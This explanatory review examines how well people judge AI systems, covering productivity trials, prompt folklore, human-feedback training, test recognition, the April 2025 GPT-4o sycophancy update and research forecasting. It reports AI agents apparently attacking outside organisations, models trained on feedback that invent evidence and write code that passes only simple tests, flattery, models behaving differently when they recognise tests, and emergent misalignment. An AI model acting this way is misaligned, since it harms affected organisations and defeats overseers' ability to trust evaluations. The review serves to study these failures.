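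Deployment supplies enough conversations, but somebody still has to notice the failure and trace it to a model. Two sets of security incidents in 2026 show how long this can take, even at companies that study their models closely. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. Later in July, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A company may discover an incident well before disclosing it, but most researchers elsewhere learn of it only from the disclosure. Anyone who felt in May that Anthropic's models were safe to test would have appeared to be right for nearly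 three months.

### A speed-up that developers felt but did not get

Programmers in METR's 2025 trial of AI tools misjudged the tools even though they used them daily. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours.

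METR measured the change in completion time as:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means AI saved time. The last two rows come from the follow-up METR (2026) published in February.

| Estimate | Change in completion time | 95% interval, or note |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | Before the tasks |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 54 people |
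| Economists' forecast | −39% | 34 people |
| Developers' own impression | −20% | After the trial |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The developers in METR's trial expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time. They took longer with it, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them almost as much time as they had expected. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, AI slowed them down by 2%, which is about 22 percentage points from their own estimate after the trial. Outside experts made less accurate predictions than the developers, although METR had described the trial to them in detail and offered to pay them for accuracy. These experts included machine learning specialists from leading AI companies and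 universities.

The same developers were good at predicting how long each job would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. So they could tell long jobs from short ones, but not whether AI would make a job longer or shorter. This is fractionated expertise, and they made both kinds of forecast on the same form.

Feedback explains the difference fairly well. A developer who expects a job to take an hour and finishes after three learns something about how long such jobs take. But he does each job only once, with AI or without it, so he never sees how long the other way would have taken or how much time AI saved or added. He may also judge his speed by how easy the work feels. Some developers said that AI made the work less effortful, and in the recordings they spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing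 output and sitting idle. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that people were trading speed for ease, so this part of the explanation remains a guess.

Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, though Becker and colleagues say that much longer experience might help. The trial was also small and took place in conditions that were hard for AI, on huge, mature codebases that the developers knew intimately, so it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general.

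It also doesn't describe the tools of 2026. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Both groups now seemed to work faster with AI, although neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial had begun to lose the developers and tasks that would show it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers by filling them in with assumptions chosen to favour AI, and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%.

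People's own estimates have risen much further. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, which is closer to what matters, they gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. They were different people with newer tools, so they could be right. But METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect the published work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

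METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may do different work, or they may have over-corrected in response to their employer's trial. METR leans weakly towards a third explanation, that knowing about the trial made their estimates more accurate. If so, one published measurement corrected their estimates more than months of daily use had corrected other people's.

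People who use AI may never see some of the problems it causes, and so may not learn from them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change all rose several times faster. The developer notices writing code faster, but a colleague reviews that code, and someone else may deal with the incident weeks later.

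### What a single trial teaches about prompts

Beliefs about how to word a request are easier to check than beliefs about productivity, because the user can try two wordings in a minute and compare the answers. Yet there is a good deal of folklore about wording, some of it based on very thin evidence. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested promises of a tip of up to $1,000, an idea taken from a social media post that said tips produced better answers.

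In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) tested beliefs about prompt wording. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 difficult science questions, repeating each question 100 times in each wording. Some prompts began with "Please" and others with "I order you". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "Please" on one question, and 63 points more often with "I order you" on another. Across all 198 questions, these differences nearly cancelled out, and the effect on GPT-4o was not significant.

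A person who tried both wordings on the first question would learn that politeness works, which is true for that question but not for the next. Someone else could learn the same rule by luck. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, whatever the wording. A user who tries each wording once has a 25% chance of seeing only the polite one succeed and a 25% chance of seeing only the blunt one succeed. Half of such users will come away with a rule, some favoring politeness and others bluntness.

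When Meincke and colleagues removed an instruction about how to format the answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by about 9 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell by about 12. The share that each model answered correctly most of the time barely changed. The instruction mainly made the models more consistent, which nobody can see from a single answer.

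Experts at the AI companies held some of these beliefs too. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published guidance that suggests giving a model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the Wharton group's fourth report, tested this advice on six models with 25 trials per question. Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult factual questions, even when the role matched the subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved modestly on one of the two sets of questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. When the role did not match the subject, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of about 10 of the 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of expertise.

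The advice to give a model a role may once have been better than it is now. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that when language models first came out, people assumed roles would really help, but that "it matters less today". Roles also change the tone and presentation of an answer, so a user who sees a more professional reply may easily mistake it for a more accurate one.

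Promises of money worked no better in the largest recent test. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. Offering payment for correct answers had no detectable effect on performance. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a small experiment with one open model, promising a reward mostly changed the style of the model's answers, such as how often it hedged.

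*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that the effects of incentives on effort and performance varied from model to model. Threatening a loss of money worked better than offering a gain in all but one model. So a piece of folklore about incentives may be true of some models, but a user would need hundreds of trials to learn which, and might have to repeat them for the next release.

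### When people's approval trains the model

Feedback can be false as well as missing, late or noisy. In what Hogarth called a wicked environment, more experience makes intuition worse. Language models can create such an environment because human ratings help shape their answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model is trained to imitate people's ratings and scores the answers in their place. If raters overlook certain mistakes, training can favour answers that contain them.

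Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to mislead people without anyone intending it. They compared small models before and after this training. In one task, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

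People approved of the models' answers more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the answers were barely more correct. In the set-up with the largest effect on evaluators, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The trained models cherry-picked evidence from the passage or invented it. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tend to write, but failed on other inputs.

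Such errors make rare failures even harder to notice. If the researcher overlooked 65% of failures, her chance of noticing none in 500 conversations would rise from 61% to about 84%.

The result is limited partly because the models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion adjustable numbers each, and the evaluators had little time. For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests, because the students typically wrote only two or three simple tests. Developers who check code thoroughly would not give such a reward. An experienced researcher with an hour would probably also catch more errors than these evaluators did.

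Still, newer studies have found the same gap between what people like and what is true. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback brought the share of answers with a perfect rating above 80%. In a test about marketplace products, it also made the model use more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which a model can supply without being right.

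People's trust in a model depends partly on things other than its accuracy. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than others, and had more trust in the competence and integrity of the model that gave them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted an AI with an objective manner less than an ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26 on average). Warning people may not be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

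The researcher in the example said her model didn't flatter. She may be right, but open flattery is the easiest kind of sycophancy to notice. If the model mostly agreed with her about her own code and research, she would have found it perceptive.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Careful evaluations avoid many of these problems, because a model's charm doesn't affect a fixed scoring rule. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how it behaves with ordinary users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews reports of such recognition in both open models and the leading companies' own. In one case, a frontier model mentioned so often that it was in a test that an outside evaluator considered its own results unreliable and declined to give an assessment of whether the model was misaligned.

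A made-up example shows how much information can be lost when a model recognises tests. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain dangerous habit. A model with the habit fails 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and none of those it does, and a model without the habit never fails. She runs 30 tests, and the model passes them all.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that it has the habit, after 30 passes |
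|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 90% | 42% |
| All | 50% |

If the model recognises every test, the 30 passes are not evidence that it lacks the habit, because a model with the habit would have passed too. They would probably still reassure her, and running more tests of the same kind would make her more confident without giving her any evidence.

Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test, but a model may notice one without mentioning it. They can also alter the model's internal activity directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites earlier work which found that this can weaken the effect of noticing a test and bring behaviour closer to what users would see. The researcher has neither tool in her week of conversations, and a long series of probing questions from one person may itself look like a test.

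A model that recognizes it is being tested doesn't always behave better, and a failure is informative whether or not the model recognized the test. Recognition mostly weakens the evidence from good results, which any claim that a model is trustworthy depends on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in which experienced people's unease was right and the measurements were wrong comes from OpenAI. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

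OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how this had happened. Before each release, staff who know the intended behaviour well spend time talking to the new version, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the update felt slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later said that doing so was "the wrong call".

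The measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Training for the update also used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied on similar evidence, such as ratings, preferences and usage, so if users reward agreement, it would favour a model that had learned to agree. The testers' impressions did not depend on this user feedback.

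Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the vibe checks. That is a fair criticism of this decision. Like the neonatal nurses, the testers sensed trouble before they could say why.

However, this is only one piece of evidence about the testers' skill, and people know about it because the update went wrong. Judging that skill would require knowing how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and how often they felt fine about bad ones. OpenAI published no such record. Suppose the testers had judged 20 updates, two of them bad, and had felt uneasy about both bad ones and six of the 18 good ones. They would have caught every bad update, but only a quarter of their warnings would have been right. The case does show that experienced testers can notice something a company's metrics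 miss, which is a good reason to investigate their unease, but not to assume it is usually correct.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative signals, even when the metrics look good. This is sensible, but if the testers' unease stops a release, the public never uses that version and the testers don't find out whether they were right. After several blocked updates, they could become very confident without ever being corrected. The company also announced an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a version before its release. If volunteers sometimes tried the versions that testers disliked, the testers would get some of that missing feedback.

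## How well researchers predict the results of AI experiments

Researchers who run experiments usually get clearer feedback than OpenAI's testers do. Someone who thinks a small network will learn faster with bigger adjustments can train it both ways and compare the scores within the hour, and those scores don't depend on anyone's approval. Larger experiments take days or weeks, but they usually produce a score too. If people who work on AI have skilled intuition about anything beyond a model's prose style, it should be about which experiments will work.

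In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave ten machine-learning researchers the descriptions and code of small training experiments and asked them which of three recipes would give the best result. The researchers chose correctly 51.0% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Two of the ten got the top score, 66.0%.

For language models, Ren and colleagues describe accuracy on questions with three options by a simple formula, in which the test-taker knows a share *a* of the answers and guesses the rest:

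Accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)/3

If the same formula holds for people, the average researcher knew about 27% of the answers and the best about 49%. That shows skill, but it also means the researchers were often guessing, even though they had complete information about each experiment.

### Three recipes and one winner

Each question described an invented dataset, such as points on two interleaved spirals that a network had to tell apart. Because the data were new, nobody could remember the answer from a paper. The recipes differed in architecture (the size and layout of the network), optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's numbers during training, including the size of each adjustment), or both. Everything else, including the length of training, stayed the same.

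To find the right answer, Ren and colleagues ran every recipe ten times with different random starting points. They kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every run of both rivals. This makes the answers very reliable, but it also makes the questions easier than many in real research, where two methods often finish close together. However, the networks were tiny and trained for at most 2,048 steps, so a researcher who had spent years on large language models may have had little practice with anything like them.

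The figure for the best researcher needs some care, because each person's score comes from only 50 questions. If someone's true accuracy is *p*, the standard error of the score is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/50)

For *p* = 0.51, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If all ten researchers were equally skilled, the highest score would be about 1.54 standard errors above the average, or around 62%. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Luck alone could account for 11 of the 15 points between the average and the best, but it is a less convincing explanation for two people scoring 66%. Among ten equally skilled people, at least one would score that high about one time in five, but two or more would do so only about one time in 50. Some of the ten were probably better than others, though the top scores would probably be lower on a second test.

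The researchers didn't become significantly more accurate as the session went on. Ren and colleagues don't say whether participants saw the right answer after each question, so the participants may have failed to learn from feedback or may not have received any.

The language models in the study took the full test of 500 questions, which makes their scores more precise:

| Who answered | All questions | Architecture only | Optimizer only | Both varied |
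|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best researcher (50 questions) | 66% | 64% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 58% | 87% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | 61% | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 38% | 84% | 77% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The models did much better on questions about optimizers than on questions about architectures. Ren and colleagues suggest that optimizer questions often contain a recognisable pattern. For instance, if a recipe makes very small adjustments and training is short, the network will hardly change from its starting point. Architecture questions lack such a pattern because width, depth and other features of the layout all interact. This fits Shanteau's finding that experts do better when a problem can be broken into parts.

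It is harder to say whether people show the same pattern. The best researcher got 12 of 16 optimizer questions right and 14 of 22 architecture questions, a difference that could easily be chance. There is also little reason to think that people are better than models at architecture questions. Ren and colleagues emphasize that this researcher beat GPT-6 Astra on them by a wide margin, but that compares the best of ten people, on 22 questions, with a model that was weak in this area. Claude Opus 5 scored 61%, close to the researcher's 64%.

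Simple formulas did well too. A decision tree that asked at most four yes-or-no questions about the recipes was right 61.8% of the time, almost 11 percentage points above the average researcher. It relied on facts like which recipe had the highest learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and Ren and colleagues say it closely resembled the rules of thumb that people used. A weighted combination of 87 facts about each question reached 74.2%. Both formulas had an advantage, since Ren and colleagues had fitted them to the answers to similar questions. Even so, the questions evidently contain valid cues, and a crude rule that consistently applies a few of them is more accurate than the average researcher. Meehl found much the same with clinicians in 1954.

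A predictor can also do well by applying good general rules without looking at the particular case. Ren and colleagues built pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different datasets, chosen so that a different recipe won on each. Four language models were right on only 46% to 50% of these questions, and they usually picked the same recipe for both datasets. Ren and colleagues suspect that human researchers understand data just as poorly, but they didn't give this version of the test to people.

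### Choosing between two published ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions closer to those researchers actually make than picking a recipe for a tiny network. Specialists read descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, and judged which had worked better. The ideas and results came from conference papers. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks, of which there had to be at least three.

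The 25 specialists all worked on language processing, and most had published on the topic they judged. Five of them considered each of 45 pairs, each spending an average of nine minutes on it, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Wen and colleagues also built a system from GPT-4.1, which they trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 29 pairs (64.4%).

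With so few pairs, neither figure is precise. The 95% interval is roughly 35% to 63% for the specialists and 50% to 77% for the system. The specialists could have modest skill that the test was too small to detect, and much of the system's seven-pair lead could be due to luck.

Wen and colleagues also report a higher figure, 60.0%, for the best specialist in each topic. They chose these specialists by their scores on the same pairs, so the figure has the same problem as the best of ten, but to a greater degree. If five people tossed coins to judge nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The comparison is rough because the specialists tended to agree with one another somewhat, while coin tosses are independent, but 60.0% is not evidence of skill.

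The specialists did not agree very much about which ideas would work. Each specialist's answer matched the majority vote 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their majority about 69% of the time, because each vote counts towards its own majority. The opinions the specialists did share were no guide to the results. Mathematical complexity was one thing that misled them. In pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had lost, they often chose it.

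This test is limited evidence about how well specialists judge research ideas. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and their own system did worse on them than on the full set of 1,585 pairs, where it was right 77% of the time. People never attempted the full set. The use of published comparisons is a bigger limitation. Most bad ideas never get into a paper, even as the losing side of a comparison, so the test doesn't measure how well researchers reject hopeless projects. Published winners may also have won partly because their inventors tuned them more carefully than the rivals.

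GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing before Wen and colleagues trained it on past outcomes, so the training seems to have taught it to use cues that were already in the descriptions. The trained system also scored 63.6% on 33 pairs involving ideas that had never been published, though that is another small sample. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of those ideas. At that rate, someone who worked 1,800 hours a year on nothing else would finish about 17 ideas a year, and would need more than 300 years to see as many outcomes as the system was trained on. People can learn from papers much faster than that, but a paper usually states its result in the first paragraph, before the reader has tried to predict it.

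### A result that nobody thought to test

Both tests gave people a short list of possible answers. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, an important result may be one that nobody has listed. In early 2025, Owain Evans of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues described such a result, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a bored user, and sometimes proposed a dinner party of leading Nazis. It gave malicious answers about 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on a selection of questions that brought out the effect.

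In an interview on an AI safety research podcast (Filan, 2025), Evans said that his team had surveyed AI and safety researchers before releasing its emergent misalignment result, and that the researchers "really did not predict this kind of thing". In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called it a "little survey" and said that the team hadn't told respondents the result was surprising. He also knew of no theory that had predicted the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by other researchers, treats the survey as evidence of an alarming gap in people's understanding of alignment.

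Asking researchers for their predictions in advance was a good idea, because a surprising result soon starts to look obvious. According to *On emergent misalignment*, some people on Twitter said that everybody had expected this result. Evans could answer that the researchers he had asked beforehand had not expected it.

We still can't tell from the survey how well researchers predict results in general. Evans gave no figures when he described it in the two interviews, and his team had an interest in the result being surprising. More importantly, they ran the survey because they already had a surprising result to ask about. If researchers correctly predicted 95 results out of 100, a survey about one of the other five would still make them look like poor predictors.

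The survey results are less worrying than how long the effect went unnoticed. Evans told Filan that it wasn't hard to discover, but that nobody had realised it existed before November 2024, although models that could probably have shown it had been available for some time. Familiarity with a model also gives little protection against a fault that its users have no reason to look for. Evans described such a case to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic had trained "helpful-only" models, which answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones, for internal tests of what its models can do. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, and the people using them to develop the next generation hadn't known.

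Evans's team didn't predict emergent misalignment either. They were studying whether models can describe their own habits, and noticed that a model trained on insecure code gave itself a low score for alignment. Jan Betley, the paper's first author, wondered whether it might really be misaligned and tried some unrelated questions. Evans at first thought the training might simply have broken the model, so the team compared it with models trained on other data, such as the same kind of code without the flaws. Those models showed almost none of the effect. Betley hadn't foreseen the result, but he recognised that something was odd and knew what to try next, which Kahneman and Klein thought experts could be good at. This is only one case, however, and researchers rarely publish papers about odd scores that led nowhere.

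### Guessing once and adjusting as results arrive

Betley's discovery suggests an objection to tests like ArchitectureIQ. Researchers rarely have to make a final choice of idea from a written description. They try something small, look at the result and revise their plan. Klein's fire commanders also adjusted their plans, and they might have looked much less skilled if he had given them a paragraph about a burning building and asked for a final answer.

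*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared human researchers with AI agents at finding ways to train a model out of faults such as sycophancy, deception and obeying harmful requests. Two of its three authors had also worked on the study of published ideas. The 28 human researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and all had written a paper on at least one fault in the study. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same faults for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

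The scoring was demanding. For each of several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance from the original model to a perfect score a method had closed:

Share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

They then combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that closed half the distance on four benchmarks and none on the fifth scored zero. Any human idea that significantly damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero.

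An agent that scored zero could see its score and try again, but the researchers could submit an idea only once and never saw how it did. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the study's results as a direct comparison of agents and researchers. They add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy trials, which biases it upwards, and that the 28 researchers may not have been the strongest in alignment.

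The number of attempts matters because the agents tried 150 ideas for each fault, while there were only about four human ideas. If every idea had been equally likely to turn out best, the agents would have had the best idea for any given fault about 97% of the time, and for all seven faults about 83% of the time, by a simple calculation that is not in the paper. The agents' wins on all seven faults are therefore close to what one would expect if people and agents had been equally good at proposing methods. The agents had probably tried 20 or more ideas by the time they overtook the best human one.

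Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run. The agents had to try the idea faithfully first, and could then improve or abandon it. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own starting point. Both kinds of run could draw on the same survey of earlier research, so this doesn't prove that human ideas are useless. But when an agent can test a new method every hour or two, a good first guess doesn't seem to help much, because most of the progress comes after the first result.

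A researcher can therefore score poorly on these tests and still be very good at research. Someone might be mediocre at predicting which of two methods will work better but very good at using the first disappointing results to work out what went wrong. None of these studies measured that ability in people. A study could do so by showing researchers the first part of an experiment and asking them to predict the rest or choose what to run next.

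This objection has limits. Ren and colleagues begin their paper with the claim that top researchers can often predict how a change will turn out before they run the experiment, and they tested that claim. Some decisions also have to be right the first time. For example, a company can't train its largest model in twenty different ways and keep the best one. And when people cite a researcher's intuition as a reason to believe something about AI, they usually mean a judgement made in advance, without the experiments that would correct it. Skill at correcting mistakes in the laboratory is of little help then, so the one-shot scores are the relevant ones.

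### Which research skills get fast feedback

Like Kahneman and Klein, Neel Nanda links learning to feedback. He works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, and mentions in *How I think about my research process* that he has supervised more than 20 papers. In *My research process*, he writes that the speed of learning depends on feedback loops, and that these are very slow for "research taste", the judgement that guides open-ended decisions. They are especially slow for high-level decisions such as which project to choose.

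Within a single project, a researcher gets feedback on some decisions much sooner than on others. She may discover a bug in her code within minutes, and learn by the end of the week that she ran the wrong experiment. It can take weeks to learn whether she was right to continue or abandon a line of work, and many months to learn whether she chose the right project. Even then the result is ambiguous, because a good idea can fail through poor execution, and she seldom learns how the project she turned down would have gone. After five years she may have debugged thousands of experiments but chosen only ten or fifteen projects. The confidence she earned from debugging could naturally carry over to choosing projects, as Kahneman thought happened with other professionals.

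Nanda recommends learning more from each case. A student can predict what a mentor will say before asking, study which ideas worked in published papers, and analyse each decision once its outcome is known. Predicting the mentor's answer gives the student feedback in minutes instead of months. But the student is then learning from a peer judgement, and will pick up the mentor's mistakes as quickly as the mentor's insights. Agreement among Wen and colleagues' specialists was low, so a student with a different mentor might have learned to give different answers.

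Nanda also warns that research taste often carries over poorly from other fields. This makes sense if taste consists largely of cues learned from particular kinds of experiments. A physicist who moves into AI brings good habits of checking results but has few of these cues. An AI researcher may face the same problem when moving between parts of the field.

Researchers may never get feedback on some alignment questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the field depends on "fuzzy" tasks, many of which are hard to supervise. The paper focuses on automated research, where AI agents and the people checking them could all miss the same systematic errors and become confident that an unsafe system is safe. Human researchers face the same difficulty when they do such work themselves. Chen and colleagues could compare people with agents only because they chose faults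 that existing benchmarks measure. No such benchmark exists for an argument that a future system will not deceive its developers. A researcher might make such arguments for her entire career and be wrong about most of them, with only her colleagues' agreement as feedback.

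## How well people close to AI forecast the next models

Anyone who forecasts what AI models will do next year has to wait a year for feedback, much longer than for a training run. But people have now scored enough of these forecasts to give some idea of how accurately researchers predict.

### An early test and its spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala were the first to directly use research on expertise to judge forecasts about AI. They compared the task of predicting when a machine would match human thinking with Shanteau's list of task features that help or hinder expert judgment. The only feature clearly in the forecasters' favour was that people expect some errors. Most of these forecasters would never find out whether they were right.

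Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between progress that takes hard work and money, which they called grind, and progress that needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. For example, predicted release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows what idea the proof needs. Many forecasters had argued that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, which treats AI as grind without showing that it needs no new idea.

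Armstrong and Sotala also examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

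*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this comparison was a mistake. The published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, so someone had apparently taken it to mean that the predictor was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

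Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who made them. AI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 27% of their predictions, compared with 54% for people working specifically on human-level AI and 13% for the miscellaneous group. The groups may well differ, although the data are very sparse. These figures don't show who was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

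The correction doesn't affect the argument from Shanteau's list, and two dates fifty years apart still can't both be right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up study of five famous predictions, again described experts as generally overconfident. As a remedy, the first paper had suggested that forecasters test themselves on nearer events.

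### Steinhardt's two good forecasts

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any model would reach on several benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The two most important were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. A year later the best score on MATH was 50.3%, while the forecast had been 12.7%. Steinhardt wrote that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress.

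In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June. The result on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The result on MMLU was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The forecasters he had commissioned again predicted far too low a score on MMLU, although they had an extra month and could have read his predictions.

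*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. That reading is generous, because the first year's "experts" were people Steinhardt had chatted with in hallways, while the second year's were Steinhardt himself and the participants in a tournament with small prizes, who were probably still overconfident about extreme outcomes. Steinhardt thought effort and self-selection explained some of the difference.

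Two results are also very little evidence of calibration. Both fell within the middle half of his forecasts, which would happen to a well-calibrated person 25% of the time. Someone so overconfident that the middle half contained only 30% of results would still get both within it 9% of the time. The two results also weren't independent. GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the record on MATH, so a delay to GPT-4 could have made both forecasts wrong.

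Steinhardt may have learned more from checking his reasons. He had listed the improvements he expected and estimated how much each would add to the MATH score. Most happened and added about as much as he had guessed, but he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. Forecasters can use a list like this to find what to change, whereas a score only shows that something was wrong.

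### A survey that was right on average

In 2016 the research project AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers on when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. For each task, the researchers estimated the number of years until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. In February 2023 a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities compared the median answers with what had happened. He judged that AI had done ten of the tasks, while the forecasts had implied about nine.

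The median answers had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time. He also tested some altered versions of the forecasts:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' median dates | 0.21 |
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every task arrives 1.5 times as fast | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

The experts were therefore about right on the overall pace and had some idea of which tasks AI would do first, though less than the total suggests. By then, AI had done four of the eight tasks they had considered at least 50% likely, and six of the 24 they had considered less likely. It had moved faster than they expected in writing and programming and more slowly in games and robotics, so their errors nearly cancelled out.

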